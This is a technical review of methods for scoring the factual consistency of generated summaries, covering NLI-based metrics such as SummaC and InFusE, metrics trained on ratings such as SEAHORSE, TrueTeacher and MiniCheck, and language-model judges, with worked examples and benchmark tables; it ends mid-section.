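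SummaC-Conv, the second metric, uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It sorts them into 50 bins from 0 to 1, and a small trained layer combines the bin counts into a single score, using one weight per bin learned from 10,000 artificial examples in the FactCC dataset. SummaC-Conv reached 74.4% balanced accuracy, 5 points above the best earlier metric, which used question answering.

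SummaC-Conv's lead over SummaC-ZS did not last on other data. In *TRUE*, its average ROC AUC was 80.0, against 81.4 for SummaC-ZS. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) tested both on a wider range of texts, and SummaC-Conv again scored lower, with 60.5 against 63.8. Its trained layer had probably adapted to the kind of data it learned from.

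### Where the maximum and the average go wrong

Suppose a source has three sentences:

1. The council will close the Elm Street library in March.
2. A health clinic will move into the building in May.
3. Residents have collected 4,000 signatures against the closure.

A summary has two: "Residents have gathered 4,000 signatures against the closure. A health clinic will take over the Elm Street library building." Both are correct, but the second draws on two source sentences. The first source sentence doesn't mention a clinic, and the second doesn't identify the building. With invented but plausible scores, the matrix is

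$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 0.02 & 0.03 \\ 0.01 & 0.15 \\ 0.97 & 0.01 \end{bmatrix}$$

with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. The column maxima are 0.97 and 0.15, so the summary scores 0.56 although everything in it is right.

Suppose the second summary sentence were instead "The council will close the Elm Street library in May", which is false. If its scores were 0.15, 0.02 and 0.01, the maxima would again be 0.97 and 0.15, and the summary would again score 0.56. Both summaries would pass a threshold of 0.5 and fail one of 0.6. Errors are even harder to detect in longer summaries because each sentence has less effect on the average. For example, nine sentences that score 0.97 and a false one that scores 0.15 average 0.89.

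Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would catch the false sentence, but it would also reject the correct summary. In Laban and colleagues' tests, this stricter rule lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%.

Zhang and colleagues matched sentences by word overlap and estimated that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine several source sentences. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences don't fit into a five-sentence window, so splitting the source into paragraphs doesn't solve the problem.

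The InFusE method starts with the source sentence most closely related to the summary sentence and adds others one at a time until the NLI model's "neutral" score stops falling. One version also splits summary sentences into shorter ones. In a BBC example, a summary sentence says that Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike, which the source supports, and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights, which it doesn't. The whole sentence's best score against any single source sentence was 0.61, on a scale adjusted for readability. After the split, the best score was 7.81 for the supported half and 1.74 for the unsupported half.

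InFusE's average ROC AUC was 65.8, compared with 63.8 for SummaC-ZS and 58.7 for a method that uses the whole document. Splitting summary sentences improved results on research papers and meetings but worsened them on CNN/DailyMail, where many summary sentences are short and close to the article's wording. None of the methods scored above 60 on chemistry papers, meetings or summaries of several news articles at once, so good results on single news articles are weak evidence of how well a method works on other kinds of text.

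### The TRUE benchmark

*TRUE* (2022) compared entailment more broadly with question answering, its main alternative at the time. Its 11 English datasets include five of summaries, three of chatbot replies based on a given text, two of claims to verify and one of paraphrases. The strongest NLI model in the study was T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that the researchers trained on ANLI. It takes the whole source as premise and the whole generated text as hypothesis. *TRUE* compared it with Q², a question-answering metric that Opitz also tested.

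The table shows average ROC AUC on nine datasets. It leaves out the two datasets of claims because SummaC's NLI model was trained on one of them, VitaminC, which includes examples from the other.

| Metric | Summaries (5 datasets) | Dialogue (3) | Paraphrases (1) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | 82.7 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
| SummaC-ZS | 80.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Q² | 77.9 | 82.2 | 89.7 | 80.7 |
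| Average of the three scores | 84.6 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 86.0 |

The overall averages are almost equal, but the entailment metrics were better on summaries. An entailment metric came first on four of the five summary datasets, and the gap was widest on a set of BBC summaries, where T5-11B scored 83.8 and Q² 70.9. Q² also uses an NLI model, to decide whether two answers agree, so the comparison isn't purely between entailment and question answering. The average of the three scores did better than any one of them, so the metrics must often fail on different texts.

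Size mattered too. A smaller T5 model trained on the same data averaged 76.8, almost 5 points less than the large one.

Some of the metrics' apparent failures were errors in the human labels. The researchers examined 80 texts that all three metrics had misjudged and found wrong labels in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 texts. But the metrics also missed real errors when most of a text was correct. In one article, French police questioned the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. In the summary, the claims are that she "worked illegally". Most questions about the summary have the same answer in the article, so the summary received a high Q² score.

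These results are now mainly of historical interest. Within a year, much smaller models passed T5-11B on the same nine datasets. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) reached 83.2 with a model of about 350 million parameters, and Wu and colleagues reached 84.8 with one of 435 million. The benchmark remained a common test for new metrics, including some trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings, but its summaries come from systems now many generations old.

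### Is entailment too strict?

One objection to the argument is that readers accept texts that the source does not strictly entail. Steen and colleagues give an example in which the source says that American pancakes are similar to Scotch pancakes, and a chatbot replies, "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Annotators labelled the reply "faithful" because they ignored the small talk. An NLI model has to classify the reply as not entailed, since nothing in the source entails that the chatbot loves pancakes.

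They found signs of this problem across whole datasets. In one, the word "I" had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03) but a clear negative correlation with T5-11B's scores (−0.40). They added phrases of this sort to ANLI examples without changing the labels, so that a model would learn to ignore them. This training, together with two other changes, weakened the negative correlation to −0.19.

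The objection is weaker for summaries, which contain little small talk, and attribution ratings are also strict. Some cases are still unclear because they depend on background knowledge, as in the article about Blackpool. Whether an NLI model or a human rater infers that the club will be relegated depends on what each has learned about football leagues.

### What "neutral" covers

An NLI model can label both harmless inferences and inventions "neutral". Steen and colleagues found about 2,700 texts in *TRUE* that people had judged faithful but an NLI model had scored near zero for entailment. The model had labelled almost all of these "neutral". By contrast, nearly every text it labelled "contradiction" was unfaithful.

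They therefore subtracted the contradiction score from the entailment score. Suppose a model gives one text 0.02 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction, and another 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. The usual score, which is entailment alone, is 0.02 for both. After subtraction, the first text gets −0.01 and the second −0.88, so the clear contradiction ranks lower.

This subtraction alone raised the average ROC AUC by 1.9 points, but most of the gain came from two dialogue datasets, which improved by 9.1 and 6.5 points. On the five summary datasets, the effect ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points. Subtraction separates contradictions from neutral texts, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless inference from an invention when the model classifies both as neutral. This seriously limits its use for summaries, because most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found in BBC summaries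 were additions. Their dataset was also the one where subtraction lowered the score, though the drop was small enough that it could be chance.

### Short training pairs and document-level data

The premises in NLI training data are also much shorter than the articles being summarised. In five standard datasets that Schuster and colleagues examined, the average premise length ranges from 17 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the articles in Laban and colleagues' benchmark average 679. In *TRUE*, the three best metrics became less accurate once the source passed about 200 tokens, although T5-11B and Q² still had a ROC AUC above 82.5 on the longest texts.

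Splitting the source is one response to this, and training on longer texts is another. Human-labelled pairs of documents and summaries are expensive, so Utama and colleagues made artificial ones. Their method, Falsesum, starts with news articles from CNN/DailyMail and single sentences from the reference summaries:

1. A program extracts short phrases about who did what from the article and the summary sentence, and blanks out some of these phrases in the summary.
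2. A language model learns to restore the original sentence by choosing from a shuffled list of phrases that includes the right ones.
3. The researchers then remove the right phrases from the list, so the model has to fill the blanks with wrong ones.

For instance, given "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges", the model produced "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." The children appear in the article, so this is an intrinsic error. To get extrinsic errors, the researchers trained the model to fill blanks with phrases that are missing from the list. The original sentence is an example of entailment and the altered one is an example of non-entailment.

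They added 100,000 examples from various sources to MNLI, trained the same small model on each mixture and tested it on four sets of summaries. The averages combine balanced accuracy on three of the sets with the share of Falke and colleagues' 107 articles for which the model's first-choice summary was consistent. Guessing would average about 50.

| Added to MNLI | Average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.4 |
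| ANLI (longer premises) | 53.2 |
| DocNLI (whole documents) | 55.4 |
| FactCC (errors made by fixed rules) | 69.0 |
| Falsesum | 74.2 |

Longer premises alone helped very little. Training on errors that resembled those in real summaries helped more. This fits the result for VitaminC, whose premises are short but whose examples often depend on a single detail. Splitting the article into sentences, with no new training data, gave a score of 66.6.

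Some of Falsesum's labels are wrong. In a manual check of 200 altered sentences, 14% of those meant to contain intrinsic errors and 19% of those meant to contain extrinsic errors were actually consistent. The "entailment" labels are also doubtful, because those examples come from CNN/DailyMail references, only about half of which are fully attributable to the article. The attributable share must be higher for single sentences, but many of these examples will still contain something the article lacks. Most of the test summaries also came from CNN/DailyMail articles, which gives Falsesum an advantage it might lose on other texts.

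### Entailment checkers in 2026

Newer checkers often keep the entailment model but compare smaller pieces. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, use a language model to break a summary into single claims. They cut the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping pieces of different sizes. The score of a claim $c$ is

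$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k p_e(k,c) - \max_k p_c(k,c)$$

where $k$ runs over the pieces, $p_e$ is the entailment score and $p_c$ the contradiction score. If any claim scores zero or less, the method flags the whole summary. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores, which a single low value pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.61 but a geometric mean of 0.25.

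This addresses both problems in the library example. Larger pieces can contain all the sentences that a claim draws on, and true claims can't obscure a false one. The method beat others that run on similar hardware on three of four benchmarks. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare it with the strongest language models or with MiniCheck, a compact checker trained on artificial errors. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), MiniCheck matches GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost.

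Many researchers now ask a general language model to judge consistency instead. But *SAUCE* (2026) returns to extracting facts and checking entailment, on the grounds that these models often miss small contradictions in fluent text.

The older approach is still in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small NLI model to score 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the trial record as premise and each summary sentence as hypothesis. Its faithfulness score is the share of sentences with an entailment score above 0.5. Even if the NLI model made no mistakes, a ten-sentence summary with one invented dosage would score 0.9.

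## Scores trained on human ratings and on machine-made labels

NLI models learn from sentence pairs that were not written as summaries. The alternative is to train a model on labelled pairs of articles and summaries to predict the label of a new pair. Human raters or a language model can provide the labels, and using a language model costs far less.

### The SEAHORSE metrics

*SEAHORSE* trains one model for each of the six questions, starting from mT5-XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters. Each model takes the article, marked "premise:", followed by the summary, marked "hypothesis:", and outputs "1" for a predicted "yes" or "0" for a predicted "no". Removing duplicates and "unsure" answers left 88,280 items for training, validation and testing.

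The training items come from articles in the validation sets of the four original collections, and the test items come from articles in the test sets. Developers can therefore use the metric to choose between versions of a summariser without leaking information about the test articles into that choice.

The score is the probability of "1", and the training determines what this probability estimates. Suppose that a share $q$ of raters would accept summaries of a certain kind. If the model gives these summaries the score $p$, its average training loss is

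$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. A perfectly trained metric would therefore give a summary 0.7 if 70% of raters from this pool would accept it. It predicts what raters will answer, including their mistakes.

These are the results for Q4, the attribution question, on the test set:

| Metric | Pearson correlation | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.55 |
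| mT5-XXL trained on XNLI (NLI data in 15 languages) | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| mT5-Large trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| mT5-XXL trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The two XXL metrics start from the same model, so the gain from 0.78 to 0.85 comes from the training data. Even mT5-Large, with 1.2 billion parameters, did better when trained on ratings than the XXL model, ten times its size, did when trained on NLI data.

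The correlation of 0.59 is also closer to the highest achievable value than it looks, because each test label is one person's answer, and two people's answers to Q4 correlate at only about 0.47 (for yes/no ratings, this correlation is nearly the same as alpha). If each rating combines a judgement that raters share with independent noise, no metric can correlate with single ratings at more than $\sqrt{0.47}$, or about 0.69.

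The learned metric's lead may come partly from recognising which source wrote a summary, because the same nine sources wrote the training and test summaries and their Q4 rates differ widely. If the six sources used in every language contributed equally, a metric that scored summaries only by their source, ignoring the article, would have a ROC AUC of about 0.67. There is no evidence that the *SEAHORSE* metric does this, but results on its own test set can't rule it out. Ratings from other projects, with other summarisers, are a better test.

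### Results on TRUE

The developers ran the Q4 metric on the English datasets in *TRUE* without further training. They compared it with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on a mixture of six NLI and related datasets. The table shows ROC AUC.

| Datasets | *SEAHORSE* metric | NLI mixture |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK (CNN/DailyMail and BBC summaries) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| SummEval (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.87 | 0.79 |
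| MNBM (BBC) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| QAGS-C (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| QAGS-X (BBC) | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Dialogue, average of three | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Claims and paraphrases, average of three | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The learned metric scores higher than the NLI model on all five summary datasets. The NLI model scores much higher on claims and paraphrases, but its training data included the training sets of all three datasets in that row. On dialogue, which neither model had trained on, their scores are close.

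The *SEAHORSE* metric's widest lead, 14 points, is on QAGS-C, even though *SEAHORSE* includes BBC articles and not the CNN/DailyMail articles used in QAGS-C. That lead depends heavily on the choice of NLI model. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) reports a ROC AUC of 0.89 on QAGS-C for T5-11B trained on ANLI. Averaged over the five summary datasets, the ROC AUC is 0.88 for the *SEAHORSE* metric, 0.83 for T5-11B with ANLI and 0.81 for the NLI mixture. A lead of five or six points is a fairer estimate of what the ratings add than the 14 points on QAGS-C.

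### Attribution and overall quality in mFACE

Aharoni and colleagues trained similar metrics on the mFACE ratings, again with one mT5-XXL model per question, and kept a tenth of the ratings for testing. They use "informativeness" to mean whether a summary is good overall. The table shows correlations with the average human rating.

| Metric | Attribution | Informativeness | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
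| NLI model | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Trained on attribution | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Trained on informativeness | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The attribution metric predicts informativeness almost as well as the metric trained for it. This is more likely to be due to the wording of the informativeness question than to the metric having learned to recognise good summaries in general. The instructions define a good summary as one that presents the important information "accurately and concisely", and a bad one as one that misrepresents the article, so an unattributable summary should usually fail on informativeness too.

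The ratings fit this explanation. For the references and all six sets of model summaries, the share rated good is 84% to 87% of the share rated attributable. If every good summary was also attributable, the two sets of human ratings would correlate at about 0.87, and even a perfect attribution metric would predict informativeness well. The NLI model, which was not trained on ratings, shows the same pattern at a lower level.

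So the correlation of 0.52 is weak evidence against the metric, but the results don't show that it measures only consistency. A proper test needs many summaries that are attributable but miss the article's main ideas, like the sentences that PaLM copied from the start of articles. *SEAHORSE* includes such summaries and asks raters about main ideas separately, but it compares each metric only with ratings for the question that metric is meant to predict.

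### TrueTeacher

Gekhman and colleagues replaced the human raters with a language model. They also wanted their training data to contain the errors that summarisers really make, whereas Falsesum inserts errors into human-written summaries. Their method has three steps:

1. Train five T5 models of different sizes to summarise BBC articles from XSum.
2. Use all five to summarise articles from CNN/DailyMail.
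3. Ask FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, whether each summary is consistent with its article.

This gave them 1.4 million labelled summaries. FLAN-PaLM judged 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, but only 14% of the largest model's.

They then trained T5-11B on these summaries and ANLI. Its average ROC AUC on the summaries in *TRUE* was 87.8, compared with 82.7 for the same model trained on ANLI alone and 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM itself. The *SEAHORSE* metric, trained on fewer than 90,000 human ratings, has about the same average, 88.4. The two metrics start from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a metric needs far fewer human ratings than machine-made labels to reach a similar score.

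A model can do better than the one that labelled its training data. Gekhman and colleagues point out that their model specialises in one task and trains on texts similar to those in the test. Training also evens out random labelling errors, though it passes on any error that the labelling model makes regularly. When ten researchers in the field checked 100 of the labels, they found 89 correct. Of the 50 summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labelled consistent, 10 were inconsistent, while only one of the other 50 was wrongly labelled. Most of FLAN-PaLM's errors thus come from accepting inconsistent summaries, so a metric trained on its labels is likely to be too lenient as well.

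Gekhman and colleagues also compared sources of training data directly by adding 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, to ANLI. The table gives average ROC AUC for T5-11B.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail summaries | BBC summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Training on Falsesum improves a metric as much as training on TrueTeacher does for the kind of article Falsesum was built from, but it makes the metric much worse on BBC summaries. TrueTeacher has an advantage in this comparison because the models that wrote its summaries were trained on XSum's BBC summaries, so they wrote in the BBC style even when summarising other articles.

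Wrong labels explain part of Falsesum's weaker results. Relabelling its examples with FLAN-PaLM raised the average score on the original *TRUE* summary datasets from 80.8 to 85.3, close to TrueTeacher's 86.4.

Researchers still use the TrueTeacher data. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) used it with ANLI to train a one-billion-parameter model, then trained the model further to check unfinished sentences, so that a summariser can avoid an unsupported word before it writes the rest of the sentence.

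### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore, a metric from 2023, draws on existing datasets instead of new labels. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), its developers converted data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrasing and summarisation, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim. They trained RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model, to predict how well the two match. To score a summary, AlignScore uses the SummaC-ZS formula, but with source chunks of about 350 tokens instead of single sentences.

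The conversion produced some bad labels. Question-answering datasets often contain only right answers, so the developers had a language model generate wrong ones, some of which were the same as the right answer or nearly so. Wang and colleagues removed such cases and used only a tenth of the data, and the same RoBERTa model's average ROC AUC rose from 83.2 to 84.1. With a stronger starting model and extra examples about names and numbers, they reached 86.4.

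They added those examples because AlignScore handled small changes badly. It gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Its score for a claim about the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when "2,000 ft" became "2000 ft".

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) uses far fewer examples, which GPT-4 wrote to train a checker on claims that depend on several source sentences. In one half of the method, Tang et al. split a human-written claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined, and then it writes a document that contains all of these sentences. To get a document that doesn't support the claim, GPT-4 writes another one with one of the sentences left out.

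The claim about the clinic in the Elm Street library, which SummaC-ZS had trouble with, is of this kind because it needs two source sentences together to support it.

The other half of the method started with real documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage in one sentence, and the researchers deleted the passage's sentences one at a time, checking after each deletion which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. The two halves together produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI.

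Tang and colleagues tested the 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten English datasets with human labels. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, using the same threshold, usually 0.5, for all datasets. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking the whole benchmark cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and 107 dollars with GPT-4.

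Model size can't explain this result, because the NLI mixture that *SEAHORSE* used for comparison has 11 billion parameters and reached only 61.0%. Tang and colleagues raised AlignScore from 70.4% to 72.7% by training it further on their 14,000 examples. They also found that splitting claims into separate facts before checking them lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points and barely changed GPT-4's.

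### LLM-AggreFact in 2025 and 2026

The public leaderboard later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports 77.4% for a newer, seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, the best result at the time. The leaders are now "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities rather than text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared these models with their own system, which uses three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

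| System | Datasets | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 10 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 10 | 74.7% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 11 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, a general language model | 11 | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4-max, a decision model | 11 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 11 | 79.5% |

The figure for Qwen3-32B comes from *HalluGuard* (2025). Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, estimate the uncertainty of its result at about one point either way, so it is effectively tied with the top score. They also note that the test labels are public, so any of the newer models may have been trained on them.

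Progress is less clear on summaries than on the average across the eleven datasets, only four of which consist entirely of summaries. On the one built from CNN/DailyMail, the small MiniCheck model scored 69.9% in 2024, while the six single models with the highest averages in November 2026 score between 63.9% and 67.8%. GauntletScore reaches 76.5%, partly because it checks each sentence of a summary separately. The two decision models it uses correctly classify about 98% of the consistent summaries but only 33% and 37% of the inconsistent ones. These figures are rough because the dataset has only 57 inconsistent summaries.

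Some of those 57 labels are probably wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each example. Two people then reviewed any example where a model contradicted the human label and its reasoning passed three further checks by language models. Of the 344 examples they reviewed, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. In the CNN/DailyMail sample, the number of "unsupported" labels fell from 47 to 21.

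The corrections moved the larger MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine models, but it came first on the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues had set aside. Its F1 score on those examples, a measure of accuracy that weighs both labels equally, was 30.9, compared with 9.4 for OpenAI's o1.

This is weak evidence that MiniCheck shares the raters' habits in borderline cases. Both scores are far worse than guessing because an ambiguous example entered this set only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to do badly on it. The corrected labels also favour language models, because people reviewed a label only when a language model disagreed with it. The study is good evidence that the labels contain many errors, but weaker evidence about which checker is best.

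### What a trained score measures

The best argument for training on ratings is that attribution is defined in terms of what readers accept, so readers' answers are the most direct evidence of it. An NLI model applies a standard learned from other texts and may reject harmless inferences. The results on *TRUE* support this argument, because the *SEAHORSE* metric performed best on summaries that other people had rated under different instructions. It must therefore have learned more than the habits of one group of raters.

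But raters share habits, and a metric trained on their ratings learns them too. If raters routinely assume that a surname on its own refers to the person they expect, as with John Mayer, the metric will learn to make the same kind of assumption. Raters who lack background knowledge may instead reject consistent summaries, and a metric can learn to do the same. In one example from Seo and colleagues, a rater has to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United.

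Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem. It removes summaries that divide raters, because these get middling scores. But a summary with an error that almost everyone overlooks scores as high as a correct one, so it passes any threshold that lets correct summaries through. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where a wrong dose can be easy to miss in a long report.

NLI models are also trained on labels from people, so an entailment score estimates how the annotators of an NLI dataset would label a pair of texts. Those annotators read short passages, in which errors are easier to spot than in a full article, and were asked to judge entailment. An NLI model may therefore be stricter than a metric trained on summary ratings, but its training data contains fewer of the errors that summarisers make. Summary ratings are better training data for predicting how readers will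 judge a news summary. When the two kinds of score disagree, researchers would need careful expert judgements of those summaries to find out which is right, because ordinary ratings favour the metric trained on them.

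## Language models as judges of consistency

A general language model can rate a summary without any training on ratings. The user prompts the model with the article, the summary and a question about attribution. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge, and some public leaderboards of hallucination rates depend on one. Judges are most appealing in languages that have no rated summaries to train a metric on, but they are hard to check in those languages because checking a judge requires rated summaries too.

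### Two ways to get a score

A plain "yes" or "no" can't rank two summaries that get the same answer. Researchers therefore often use the probability that the model gives to each possible rating. If the possible ratings are $s_i$ and the model's first output token is $s_i$ with probability $p(s_i)$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a model rates summaries from 1 to 5. For one summary, it gives probability 0.1 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.3 to "5". Weighting each rating by its probability gives a score of 4.2. For another summary, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 3.8. The most likely rating is 4 in both cases, but the weighted scores differ.

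Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, take this method from an earlier metric, G-Eval, and use only the ratings 0 and 1, to match *SEAHORSE*. The sum then reduces to the probability of "1", which is also what the *SEAHORSE* metric outputs. But a general model has not been trained to fit this probability to raters' answers, and it may put much of its probability on other tokens. If "1" gets 0.3, "0" gets 0.1 and words that could open a sentence get the remaining 0.6, the score is 0.3, even though "1" is three times as likely as "0". Dividing by the combined probability of the two ratings would give 0.75.

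The other method, GPTScore, never asks for a rating. The prompt tells the model to generate a faithful summary of the article, and the score measures how probable the existing summary is as a continuation. For a summary of $N$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the model's probability for token number $t$, given the prompt (which contains the article) and all earlier tokens. The score is the average of the logarithms:

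$$\text{GPTScore} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

Dividing by $N$ keeps long summaries from scoring lower only because they have more tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 have logarithms of −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, so the score is their average, −1.07. All scores are zero or below, and no natural cut-off separates consistent from inconsistent summaries.

GPTScore measures consistency only to the extent that unsupported words are improbable, and unusual wording is improbable too. In a 30-token summary, replacing a correct name that has probability 0.5 with a wrong one that has probability 0.01 lowers the score by 0.13. An accurate paraphrase that halves the probability of five tokens lowers it by 0.12. A fact the model learned in training may be probable even if the article doesn't mention it, and models that give ratings can also rely on what they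 learned in training.

### Judges against the SEAHORSE ratings

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025), who also helped develop *SEAHORSE*, compared language-model judges directly with a trained metric. He gave six models the instructions that the *SEAHORSE* raters had received and asked for a yes/no answer on attribution. He tuned the prompt on the validation set to reduce the effect of its format. The table compares his results with the published *SEAHORSE* baselines.

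| Scorer | Pearson correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mT5-XXL trained on NLI data | 0.43 | |
| mT5-XXL trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings | 0.59 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.45 | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 72.1% |

Every judge did worse than the trained metric, but all except Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better than the NLI model. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5, which Gehrmann ran with a high reasoning budget, had the same correlation as GPT-4o and lower accuracy. He concludes that it is unclear whether judges now match trained metrics on attribution, but that they could be useful where no ratings exist to train on.

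The judges and the baselines may have been scored on different test items. Gehrmann left out the WikiLingua how-to guides because the data were not available, so the judges rated 7,793 of the 18,330 test items, all of them news. The baseline figures equal those published for the whole test set. Pearson correlation depends on the mix of summaries, so the trained metric could score higher or lower than 0.59 on the news items alone.

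The judges were also at a disadvantage because they answered "yes" or "no", while the trained metric gives a graded score. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that half the summaries are attributable, and that the metric's scores for attributable and unattributable summaries form two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The metric's ROC AUC of 0.85 then implies

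$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.85) \approx 1.47 \qquad r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}} \approx 0.59$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. This $r$ matches the published correlation, so the assumptions are at least not far off. If a threshold halfway between the curves turns the same scores into yes/no answers, the correlation drops to $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, or 0.54. On this estimate, about half of the metric's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the form of the answer.

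Two *SEAHORSE* raters' answers correlate at only about 0.47, so the better language-model judges match a rater about as well as a second rater does. The trained metric can match a rater more closely than either a judge or a second rater can, because it learned from the whole pool of raters, which averages out their individual quirks.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the items. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the texts. Their accuracies also reveal how often they contradicted the rater together. If both match the rater on a share $x$ of the items, then

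$$0.739 + 0.702 = 2x + 0.11$$

because on the 11% where the judges disagree, exactly one of them matches. So $x$ is about 0.67, and on the remaining 22% both judges gave the answer that the rater did not. Some of that must be rater error. Agreement between raters suggests that roughly one rating in six is wrong, but even if both judges were right in every one of those cases, they would still share a mistake on about 6% of the items. Two judges that agree are thus weaker evidence than two independent raters would be.

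All six judges scored lowest on English, which is surprising given how much English text they learned from. English is the only language in this test with summaries from the T5 models, whose errors may be harder to spot, though this is a guess. The choice of articles and disagreement among raters seem unlikely to explain the low scores. The English items are all BBC articles, but so are the Vietnamese ones, and although English raters agreed with each other less than most, Vietnamese raters agreed even less.

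These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger. A stronger judge will not necessarily correlate much better with human ratings, because noise in single ratings caps the correlation at about 0.69, and catching an error that the rater missed lowers the correlation.

### When fine-tuned judges do worse

Gehrmann contrasts his result with *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-4 performed much better than fine-tuned judges. Huang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to rate chatbot answers. Two of these can score a single text, so Huang's team ran them on HaluEval, which includes summaries with and without hallucinations. GPT-4 classified 72.0% of the summaries correctly and GPT-3.5 62.6%, compared with 53.1% for the fine-tuned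 Auto-J and 44.5% for Prometheus.

The two fine-tuned judges scored 53.5% and 46.6% with their original, general prompts, and did no better when prompted specifically about hallucination. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned them into single-task classifiers, which apply the standard they learned regardless of the prompt.

The same judges did well on data like their training data. Prometheus reached a correlation of 0.86 on its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had produced the scores that both were trying to match. The *SEAHORSE* metric had the same advantage in Gehrmann's comparison, which used the same question, raters and summarisers as the metric's training data. The two studies therefore conflict less than Gehrmann suggests, since both found that a fine-tuned model can beat a general one on data like its training data.

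They don't show which does better on unfamiliar summaries. The *SEAHORSE* metric did somewhat better than the general model FLAN-PaLM on the summaries in *TRUE*, but those are in English, and FLAN-PaLM is older than any of Gehrmann's judges.

### Small open models and steering

Casola and colleagues used the *SEAHORSE* languages other than English to test models small enough to run on modest hardware. The table gives the correlations with attribution ratings when the prompt is in English. "Rating" means the probability-weighted rating of 0 or 1.

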